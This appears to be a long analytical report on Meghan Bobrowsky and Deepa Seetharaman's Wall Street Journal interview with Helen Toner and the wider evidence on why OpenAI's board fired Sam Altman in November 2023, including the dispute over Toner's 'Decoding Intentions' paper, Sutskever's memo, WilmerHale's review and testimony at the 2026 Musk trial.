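# Meghan Bobrowsky's Wall Street Journal reporting on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023

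## Bobrowsky, the Journal's reporting team and the OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman got his job back five days after the firing. That December, Meghan Bobrowsky, a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal (the Journal), published an interview with Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him.

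Bobrowsky has covered technology for the Journal from California since 2021. The Journal moved Bobrowsky to the Meta beat in December 2024, according to *WSJ taps Bobrowsky to cover Meta* (Roush, 2024), published on the trade site Talking Biz News. Roush writes that Bobrowsky had interned at the Miami Herald, the San Francisco Chronicle and the Philadelphia Inquirer, among others, and had been editor-in-chief of The Student Life, the student newspaper of the Claremont Colleges in California. Bobrowsky graduated from Scripps, one of those colleges.

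### Who wrote what

Only one story about Altman's firing is certainly Bobrowsky's. Bobrowsky and Deepa Seetharaman interviewed Toner about the vote and its aftermath for *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023), published on 7 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return. A copy on the Australian site Kanebridge News carries only Bobrowsky's name, but Bobrowsky's own post about the story credits both reporters, so the byline was joint. Fortune's write-up, published the same afternoon as *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), credits the Journal without naming either reporter.

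Three other reporters, Keach Hagey, Berber Jin and Seetharaman, had the most prominent bylines during the crisis week. They wrote "OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO", the Journal's main story of the first weekend, with a contribution from Tom Dotan. All four shared the byline on a 19 November piece about Altman's "counter-rebellion". Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin then wrote "Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI", a long reconstruction published on 22 November. Corinne Ramey also helped with the week's coverage, and Robert McMillan profiled Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman. Two further Journal pieces, "Adam D'Angelo Bridges the Past, Future for OpenAI Board" and "Larry Summers Is OpenAI's Surprise Pick to Chart Path Forward", covered members of the board that took over.

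Seetharaman is the only reporter who worked on both the crisis-week coverage and the Toner interview. Hagey went on to write a book about OpenAI, and much of the inside detail that circulated later comes from that book, not from Bobrowsky's reporting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt from the book.

The two sets of stories also use different kinds of sources. The Journal's reporters could not reach any board member over the first weekend, and they relied on an unnamed "person familiar with the board" for the directors' view. Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, spoke on the record in her interview, though the article also used unnamed sources for much of what had happened between the two of them.

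### How OpenAI worked in 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. They deliberately avoided the usual arrangement at technology companies, in which a founding chief executive owns part of the company and answers to a board on which investors have seats. Training AI models takes billions of dollars, so in 2019, shortly after becoming chief executive, Altman created a commercial company under the nonprofit to raise that money.

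By 2023 OpenAI had several layers. The nonprofit board ran OpenAI, Inc., the charity at the top. The charity owned and controlled a for-profit company, which controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the business Microsoft had invested in. OpenAI Global was a "capped-profit" company, meaning it limited how much investors could earn. A holding company belonging to employees and other investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority share. The Journal's reporters called the commercial side the for-profit arm.

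Microsoft was OpenAI's most important backer. It had invested $13 billion, and The Wall Street Journal gave its holding as 49% of a for-profit arm worth nearly $30 billion. A planned sale of employees' shares, which the firing put on hold, would have valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was the second-largest shareholder. In December 2023, while British and American regulators were looking into the relationship, Microsoft stated that it held no stake in OpenAI. Either way, Microsoft had no vote in November on who ran the company. Like the other investors, it had a claim on profits but no control.

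OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time. Altman held no equity, which left him with less influence over the board than a founder normally has. Bylaws dating from January 2016 allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Altman had helped to design this arrangement and often pointed out that the board could fire him. After it did, he told friends it was ridiculous that the major shareholders had no say, according to people who spoke to the Journal's reporters.

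The board needed nobody's permission on 17 November and asked for none. Investors had no vote against it, and Microsoft and Thrive heard the news minutes before the public did. But the rules could not oblige investors or employees to stay, which gave both groups a good deal of leverage over the board. Microsoft's investment included computing power that OpenAI needed to train its models, and Robison described Microsoft as moving quickly to use that as a bargaining chip.

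The directors' legal duty was also unusual. OpenAI's board had a mandate to "humanity", as Bobrowsky and Seetharaman put it, whereas a company's board ordinarily looks after the company and its shareholders. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone.

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. This report uses the one in the Toner interview, an AI system that can do tasks better than most humans. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work, which is narrower in one way and more demanding in another. Robison called AGI "superintelligent", a word that many people in the field reserve for something well beyond it. By any of these definitions, OpenAI hoped to build AGI but had not yet done so in 2023, so the board was answerable for a future goal as well as for a business already selling products.

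### The directors

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and nobody had replaced them by November: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The directors who wanted Altman out had exactly four votes, and if any one of them had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three.

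Ilya Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. He was a co-founder, its chief scientist and joint head of "Superalignment", a project to prevent harm from future AI systems more capable than people. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* puts the project's share of the company's computing power at 20%. Sutskever convened the video call on which Altman was fired, according to Journal reporting that Fox Business cites.

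Adam D'Angelo, Facebook's first chief technology officer, co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora and was its chief executive in 2023. He joined OpenAI's board in 2018. In December 2022, Quora launched Poe, a service that gives users access to several AI chatbots. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep a seat after Altman came back.

Helen Toner, then 31, was an Australian researcher and director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. She had a degree in chemical engineering from the University of Melbourne, and had worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI before helping to set up the Georgetown centre. In 2021 she took over the OpenAI board seat of Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's wife had co-founded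 Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Altman welcomed Toner's appointment and said her "emphasis on safety" was critical to OpenAI's mission.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was an adjunct senior management scientist at the Rand Corporation, a policy research organisation. She and Toner were the only women on the board.

Both women also had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some have earned a lot of money in order to give it away, the example used in the Toner interview. Others give priority to reducing the risks from AI. Robison described effective altruism as a philosophy that errs on the side of caution in building AGI, which is a fair description of only that part of the movement. Open Philanthropy made its grants on effective-altruist principles, and Toner had been an active member of the movement,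 though by 2023 she had begun to distance herself from it. McCauley had connections to organisations that promote it. Some of Altman's supporters, including the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, blamed the movement for the firing. However, the Toner interview links only these two directors to it, and two votes alone could not have removed Altman.

The other two board members, Altman and Greg Brockman, lost their seats. Altman also lost his job as chief executive. Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, had been chairman, and the board meant to keep him on as an employee. OpenAI announced that he would stay in his role, "reporting to the CEO", as quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from the same day, but he resigned within hours.

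### The six days

- Friday 17 November: the board fires Altman at about noon in San Francisco and names the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive; Brockman and three senior researchers resign.
- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft, Thrive and other investors work to bring Altman back, and the board discusses his return.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman go to OpenAI's offices to negotiate; the board appoints Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive.
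- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman; most of OpenAI's employees sign the staff letter, and Sutskever, who also signs, posts on X that he regrets his part in the board's actions.
- Tuesday 21 November: talks on Altman's return continue into the night.
- Wednesday 22 November: OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new initial board, which Fortune (2023) lists as Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, in the chair, with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

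## What Helen Toner told the Journal

Toner left the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and afterwards posted a short defence of the vote to X. She wrote that the decision "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. Robison, who quoted the posts in Fortune, noticed that Toner wished the staff and the new directors well but did not mention Altman. Toner then spoke to Bobrowsky and Seetharaman for a short article, in which she said rather little and refused to answer the most important questions.

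### On the record and off it

Toner told Bobrowsky and Seetharaman on the record that the directors' "goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI" and make it better able to achieve its mission. The reporters paraphrased her as saying that the board voted to fire him over a lack of trust, not over safety. She also said that dismissing Altman on that ground was consistent with the board's duty to ensure that OpenAI built AI responsibly. In an earlier post on X, she had explained that the board could not do its job of supervising the company if it could not rely on what the chief executive told it.

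None of this was new, since the nonprofit board had sent staff a memo after appointing Shear denying that the decision was about "product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances". The memo appears in Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023), *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, a version of the Journal's long November reconstruction. Toner did add, on the record, her side of an argument with OpenAI's lawyer about the directors' fiduciary duty. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman quote about 110 words of what Toner told them, roughly half of them about the lawyer.

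Toner declined to give specific details of why the four directors had voted to fire Altman. She did not answer questions about her dealings with him and would not say whether she would have done anything differently, although she did say that her intentions had been good. The reporters give no reason for her silence. On the day of the firing, OpenAI's executives had spent about 40 minutes on a video call pressing the directors for examples of Altman's lack of candour, and the directors had refused, citing legal reasons. Toner may have been under the same constraint in December.

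The unnamed sources were more forthcoming. They described the directors, including Toner, as surprised that so many employees were willing to leave and that management sided so firmly with Altman. They also supplied nearly everything in the article about the quarrel between Altman and Toner. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman identify them only as people familiar with the situation, the matter or the directors' thinking. Those descriptions would fit a director, a director's adviser or an OpenAI executive, so a reader cannot tell how independent the sources were of Toner or of each other. This is a weakness because every damaging claim about Altman's conduct in the article depends on these sources. The republished text also contains no reply from Altman or OpenAI.

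### The dispute over "Decoding Intentions"

The quarrel began with "Decoding Intentions", a policy paper that Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in October 2023. "Decoding Intentions" asks how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions about AI and judge other people's. It focuses on "costly signals", which CSET's summary defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down.

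The authors describe four ways for a signal to be costly:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the outset, for instance by building facilities to test AI systems.
- Installment costs: accepting a price that falls due later.
- Reducible costs: paying up front, with a chance of earning the money back.

Two of the paper's three case studies are about military AI and governments' efforts to promote "democratic AI". OpenAI comes up in the third, which is about companies releasing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

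That case study compared two companies' attempts to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI had published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and the company's work to reduce them. Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The study described the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic stood to lose future revenue, and as a step that made the company's commitment to safety more credible. It described the system card as a less successful signal, largely because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

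The sentences that caused the trouble were about the release of ChatGPT. Toner and her co-authors wrote that it had created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", which then hurried out products of their own. They wrote that Anthropic, by waiting, had avoided "stoking the flames of AI hype" and the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Altman therefore had something to object to, because an OpenAI director had co-written a comparison that favoured a competitor. But the comparison was a small part of a paper about signalling, which also presented the system card as an example of a company going beyond public statements. Neither of the two Journal stories mentions the system card.

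Altman confronted Toner after publication and said she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly. The New York Times obtained an email in which he made this complaint. According to Futurism, Altman thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

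According to Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. Some OpenAI executives replied that everything about the company ends up in the press. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman left this exchange out of the December article, which is a pity, because it shows that Toner accepted part of the criticism before the dispute turned into an attempt to remove her.

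According to the unnamed sources in the Toner interview, Altman then approached other directors and tried to convince each of them to get rid of Toner. Some of the directors later compared notes and concluded that Altman had left one director with the misleading impression that another thought Toner should go. Several directors already doubted his honesty, and the sources described this as one of a series of episodes that reduced their trust in him.

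A chief executive can properly tell directors that a colleague has damaged the company and should leave, and Altman was also a director with a vote on the matter. The serious allegation is that he misreported a fellow director's views to win support.

A false report of one director's view could matter because removing Toner would have taken four of the board's six votes. Even with the vote of Brockman, his closest ally on the board, Altman would have needed two more from Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley. If one of those three believed that another already supported the removal, they would have thought their own vote would decide it.

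Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day of the settlement, argued that the paper was a pretext and that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint a friendly replacement and then more allies. Gwern thought both sides understood this, and that it was why the board had been unable to agree on new directors all year. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a guess about the directors' loyalties. With Toner gone, Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote for a majority of the remaining five. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley all voted against Altman in November, and they could have outvoted him even without Toner.

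In 2025 Keach Hagey named the people involved, reporting in the Journal that Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of the paper, and that McCauley had said no such thing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, considered this alone sufficient grounds for firing Altman. Mowshowitz had already concluded in 2023 that Altman deserved to be fired, so that judgment is less informative than Hagey's reporting.

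The episode came up again in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. McCauley testified, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) also reports that Altman lied to another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. Toner testified that Altman steered people through "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" (quoted in The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?*, 2026).

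Musk's lawyer listed the former colleagues, including Toner and McCauley, who had accused Altman under oath of lying or misleading them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

McCauley is a good witness to what she wanted, but she wasn't part of the conversation between Altman and Sutskever, so she doesn't know firsthand what Altman said or whether he meant to deceive. Altman's account of a miscommunication is hard to reconcile with Hagey's version, in which he attributed a definite opinion to McCauley that she had never expressed. It fits better with the wording in the Toner interview, where he "left a misleading perception". The evidence strongly suggests that Sutskever was left with a false idea of McCauley's view. The evidence that Altman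 misled him deliberately is weaker, although the directors who worked with Altman believed he did.

While his job was still under negotiation, Altman offered to apologise for how he had treated Toner over the paper, but he returned to the company without doing so, people familiar with the matter told the reporters. They did not say whether Toner had asked for an apology or why Altman never made one.

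### Effective altruism and Vinod Khosla

The paper came out at a bad time for anyone at OpenAI with ties to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the movement's most famous supporter, was on trial for fraud that October, and a jury convicted him in early November. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin reported that OpenAI's leaders were afraid the press would paint them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and that they were worried partly about Toner. Her employer, CSET, received money from Open Philanthropy, where she used to work. Two days before the firing, staff discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and a senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence". Altman came to feel that people who were too concerned with safety and influenced by the movement had taken over the board.

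The investor Vinod Khosla made the same complaint publicly and far more harshly in an essay published during the crisis by The Information, a technology news site. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman quote the essay at some length. In one passage, Khosla questioned Toner's competence, writing that "fancy titles" like hers at Georgetown can give people "a false sense of understanding" of how entrepreneurs innovate. In the other, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", and their misapplication of it, could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world.

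Khosla had a point about experience. Toner's career had been in research and policy, and the directors' surprise at the staff revolt suggests that they had misjudged the company. But D'Angelo had co-founded and run a technology business, and he voted the same way. Khosla's charge about effective altruism is weaker. In the passages quoted, he offers no evidence that anyone voted as they did because of the movement's ideas. He was also an investor, angry at a board whose legal duty was to a mission, not to investors.

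Toner did not answer Khosla directly in the interview. She said effective altruism "has changed quite a lot since 2014, as have I". Bobrowsky and Seetharaman don't report why she had moved away from the movement, or whether she thought her old convictions had any bearing on the vote. In their introduction, they present Toner as a symbol of the tension between AI-safety advocates and people who put technological progress first, but in the next paragraph they report her saying that safety was not the reason for firing Altman. Robison did something similar in Fortune, reporting Toner's denial and then describing effective altruism as apparently "at the core of the clash".

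### The article as journalism

Bobrowsky and Seetharaman's story appears to be the first interview about the firing with any of the four directors who voted for it. Sutskever had posted his regret on X, and Toner had posted her defence, but neither had taken questions in public. Robison wrote that Toner had "finally" told her side. A fuller account came in May 2024, when Toner gave examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty on a podcast. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called those her first extensive remarks since the firing, and The Star (2024), a Malaysian newspaper, called them her first detailed account. Both descriptions are fair, given how little Toner had been willing to say in December.

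The New York Times reported Altman's attempt to remove Toner before the Journal did, during the week of the crisis, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* confirms. Charles Duhigg then described it in the New Yorker, and Bobrowsky and Seetharaman acknowledge that he had already reported parts of their account. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises Duhigg's version, in which Altman set directors against one another to force Toner out.

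Duhigg reported that several directors felt Altman had misrepresented them as supporters of Toner's removal, and he had a source who accused Altman of lying about what other people thought. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman reported only one conversation and one false impression, in milder language. Hagey's later reporting also describes one conversation, with Sutskever about McCauley. The Journal's more cautious version has therefore held up well on the facts, even if several of the people involved would now choose a stronger word than "misleading".

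The main gap in the article is what Toner left unexplained. The article reported that the directors had stopped trusting Altman and described one incident that had contributed, but it didn't specify the "series of actions" behind the rest of their distrust. Bobrowsky and Seetharaman told readers which questions Toner had declined to answer, which is better than presenting the dispute over the paper as the whole explanation.

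Other reporters noticed the gap at once. In *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman*, Al-Sibai complained that Toner was "still staying mum where it matters" because she had been fairly open about how the failed ousting unfolded but terse about the reasons for it. Al-Sibai was right about that. But she also wrote that Toner had suggested a company lawyer forced her to resign, whereas Toner described the lawyer's argument as an intimidation tactic and said she had disagreed with it.

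Some of the other coverage changed the Journal's story. Robison, citing the Journal's anonymous sources, wrote that Toner and Altman had clashed frequently since 2021, but the republished interview describes only the dispute over the paper. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports that Altman misled Toner herself, but the Journal's sources had said that he misled one director about another's opinion. The article also lists Altman's criticism of the paper among the main reasons for the firing, "at least from Toner's perspective", although Toner had refused to tell the Journal her reasons.

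## Was Altman fired over trust or over safety?

Toner's silence about her reasons allowed very different explanations of the vote. Evidence published since then supports the directors' claim that they had stopped trusting Altman, and shows that safety was one of the subjects on which they distrusted him.

### The competing explanations

The directors who fired Altman said they had lost trust in him gradually. Their announcement on 17 November said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). On this account, it hardly matters what any particular falsehood was about.

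Altman and his supporters saw a successful chief executive brought down by directors who worried too much about safety and had absorbed the ideas of effective altruism. They pointed out that the board could not give an example of what he had done wrong, and staff repeated the complaint in their letter. Under oath, Altman gave a milder account, saying there had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. That is close to the board's wording, except on who was to blame.

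A third reading is that the directors distrusted Altman partly because of what he told them about safety. Toner's remark to Bobrowsky and Seetharaman that firing him over trust was consistent with the duty to build AI responsibly suggests this. Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses the safety explanation as "a false narrative" spread largely by Altman's allies. But he is mainly disputing the claim that safety advocates set out to destroy OpenAI, and his own list of Altman's offences includes several about safety approvals.

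### How the Journal's explanation changed

In its story from the first weekend, The Wall Street Journal gave two explanations for the firing but said it could not determine the exact reason. It reported that tension had been building for weeks over the rapid expansion of OpenAI's commercial products, which some directors thought violated the company's charter to develop safe AI. It also cited a person familiar with the board, who attributed the decision to a mounting loss of trust but declined to give examples.

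The same story quoted a note to staff from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who ruled out "malfeasance" and problems with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called the firing a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". But Lightcap was not a director, and OpenAI's executives were still pressing the board for its reasons that weekend, so his note is weak evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

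By Monday the Journal had reported another factor in the firing. Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey wrote in *OpenAI's Path Ahead Is Unclear as Employees Threaten to Quit* (2023) that the directors did not have a clear picture of Altman's business activities outside OpenAI. He was exploring a consumer device with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, and a startup that would make cheap chips for training AI, for which he had spent weeks trying to raise money in the Middle East. People familiar with the board's thinking said that trust had fallen so low that the directors worried about how OpenAI's technology might be used, but the reporters could not find out more.

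The same story quoted the board's denial that safety, pace or finances had caused the decision. That denial is hard to reconcile with the first weekend's report of a disagreement over rapid commercial expansion, which is a matter of pace. The most likely explanation is that the disagreement was real but did not by itself cause the vote. Boards often disagree with a chief executive for much longer than a few weeks without firing anyone.

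In December, Bobrowsky and Seetharaman attributed the trust explanation to Toner on the record. They did not mention Altman's outside ventures. Since November, the Journal had reported on commercial expansion, then Altman's side projects, then his treatment of Toner. All three could have contributed to a loss of trust, but the Journal had not yet shown that Altman had told the board anything false about OpenAI's work.

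### What Altman allegedly kept from the board

Toner gave the first examples in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. The best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment.

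Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT launched, supported Toner's account at the 2026 trial. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But she had left the board before the firing, so she was not defending a vote of her own.

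Toner also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the excerpt from Hagey's book, says this surprised the board because Altman's ownership meant OpenAI's investors would not receive any of the fund's profits. Altman accepted that he owned the fund but said that he did not benefit from it, and that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. This may well answer a charge of enrichment, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to find out for themselves. The fund also has nothing to do with AI safety, so it fits the trust explanation and doesn't support the others.

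Toner's third example on the podcast was about safety. She said that on multiple occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. She did not go into detail, but Hagey later published specific cases.

According to Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not mention the test to the directors.

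The claim about the three enhancements is the most important evidence for the combined reading. It is specific, it concerns something Altman told the whole board, and it should be possible to check it against the committee's records. Those records would be much better evidence than the insider accounts Hagey worked from. Toner, the insider who checked the approvals, was one of the people with most reason to justify the vote. The India test is a weaker charge against Altman, since Microsoft ran the test and his alleged fault was keeping quiet about it. Altman has answered such claims only with the general denial he gave in court.

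### Sutskever's memos and Murati's screenshots

Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever came to her with concerns. Sutskever testified in Musk's case on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows him saying that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. Departures from the board in 2023 changed that.

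After talking to Sutskever, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever criticised Brockman in a second memo.

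Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained the material for a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, and described about 70 pages of memos, messages and photographs. Their higher count may include the memo on Brockman. They reported that the file contained allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

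According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker also had more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. He took them while working at OpenAI, which he left years before the firing. The notes can show that distrust of Altman existed before 2023, but Amodei now heads a competitor, and we cannot learn from them what the directors knew when they voted.

The 52-page memo refutes the argument on Altman's side that the directors had no examples to give. They had dozens of pages of them in November 2023 but refused to share any. Mowshowitz reads Hagey as saying they stayed silent partly to protect Mira Murati.

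Murati, the chief technology officer, was the source of most or all of Sutskever's screenshots. She had told directors that she had doubts about Altman's leadership. According to Hagey's reporting, Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. The board made her interim chief executive without telling her why it had fired Altman. Protecting her identity as a source can't explain why the board kept the reason from her.

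One section of the memo is directly about safety. It accuses Altman of telling Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, did not need review by the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, reportedly denied saying this.

When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about this allegation, he said he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He had taken Murati's word for it, as he had for a claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever could not recall discussing with the board whether to contact any of them.

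The directors should have made those calls. Two of the people who could have confirmed or corrected the story, Kwon and Murati, worked at the company. Still, Eddy did not show that the allegation was false. When she asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. Some of his complaints were also first-hand. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

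Sutskever had little to gain from making Altman look bad. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he confirmed at the trial in May 2026 that he had written the memo.

Murati's testimony supports the general charge. She said that Altman was at times deceptive, and that she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also said that he had undermined her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet Murati, who supplied most of the directors' evidence, wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed them for a fuller justification. This suggests that someone could believe most of the allegations and still think firing Altman was a mistake.

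### What WilmerHale and the jury decided

On 8 December 2023, the day after the Toner interview appeared, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, some with members of the old board. OpenAI released a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the board acted because of a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". It agreed with the board's message to staff that safety, pace and finances had not been the cause, and it also ruled out OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners as a cause. This strongly supports the directors' account of their motives, especially because the board that replaced them commissioned the review.

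The summary is much less helpful on whether the directors were right to distrust Altman. WilmerHale found that their announcement "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it, but the summary does not say whether Altman had been less than candid. It says that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that if Hagey's facts are true, the directors had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman.

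The lawyers were more definite about the board's mistakes. They said the directors had rushed, had not investigated fully and had not let Altman respond to their concerns. Fortune (2024) led its report with these criticisms. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

OpenAI has published only the summary. The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale's inquiry did not produce a written report for release, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers concluded about the three GPT-4 enhancements or the argument over GPT-4 Turbo, the findings that would most help settle the question. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

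Musk's lawsuit made much of the evidence public, but the jury did not decide why the board fired Altman or whether he had lied to it. It found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had expired.

Some of the testimony about safety rested on assumed facts, so it was not evidence of what happened. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was required (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever, who put the GPT-4 Turbo allegation in his memo, had already admitted that he did not know whether the review took place.

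### How much safety had to do with it

The claim that a safety faction had captured the board looks weak after Sutskever's deposition. He did more than any other director to prepare the firing, and he was not an ally of Toner's. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was "a strange thing for her to do", and at one point supported removing her from the board. Much of his memo was about how Altman managed people.

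Altman's supporters can also cite Sutskever's testimony in the deposition that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the others were "a lot more supportive", and that he remembered Toner as the most supportive. This shows that those directors were willing to hand OpenAI to a competitor known for its emphasis on safety. It is weaker evidence of why they had voted to fire Altman, because they discussed the merger while looking for a way out of a crisis, and the talks ended almost at once.

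The evidence is even weaker for the theory that a scientific breakthrough frightened the board. On 22 November 2023, news reports claimed that staff had warned the directors about Q*, a project to improve AI's mathematical reasoning, which could reportedly solve problems at a grade-school level. Q* probably had little or nothing to do with the vote. Toner later rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the directors, WilmerHale's summary rules out the pace of development as a cause, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, had wanted Altman gone for at least a year.

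McCauley's testimony comes closest to joining the two explanations, because she distrusted Altman and thought AI safety made the problem urgent. She described "buckets of concerns" about him: lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She also said that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

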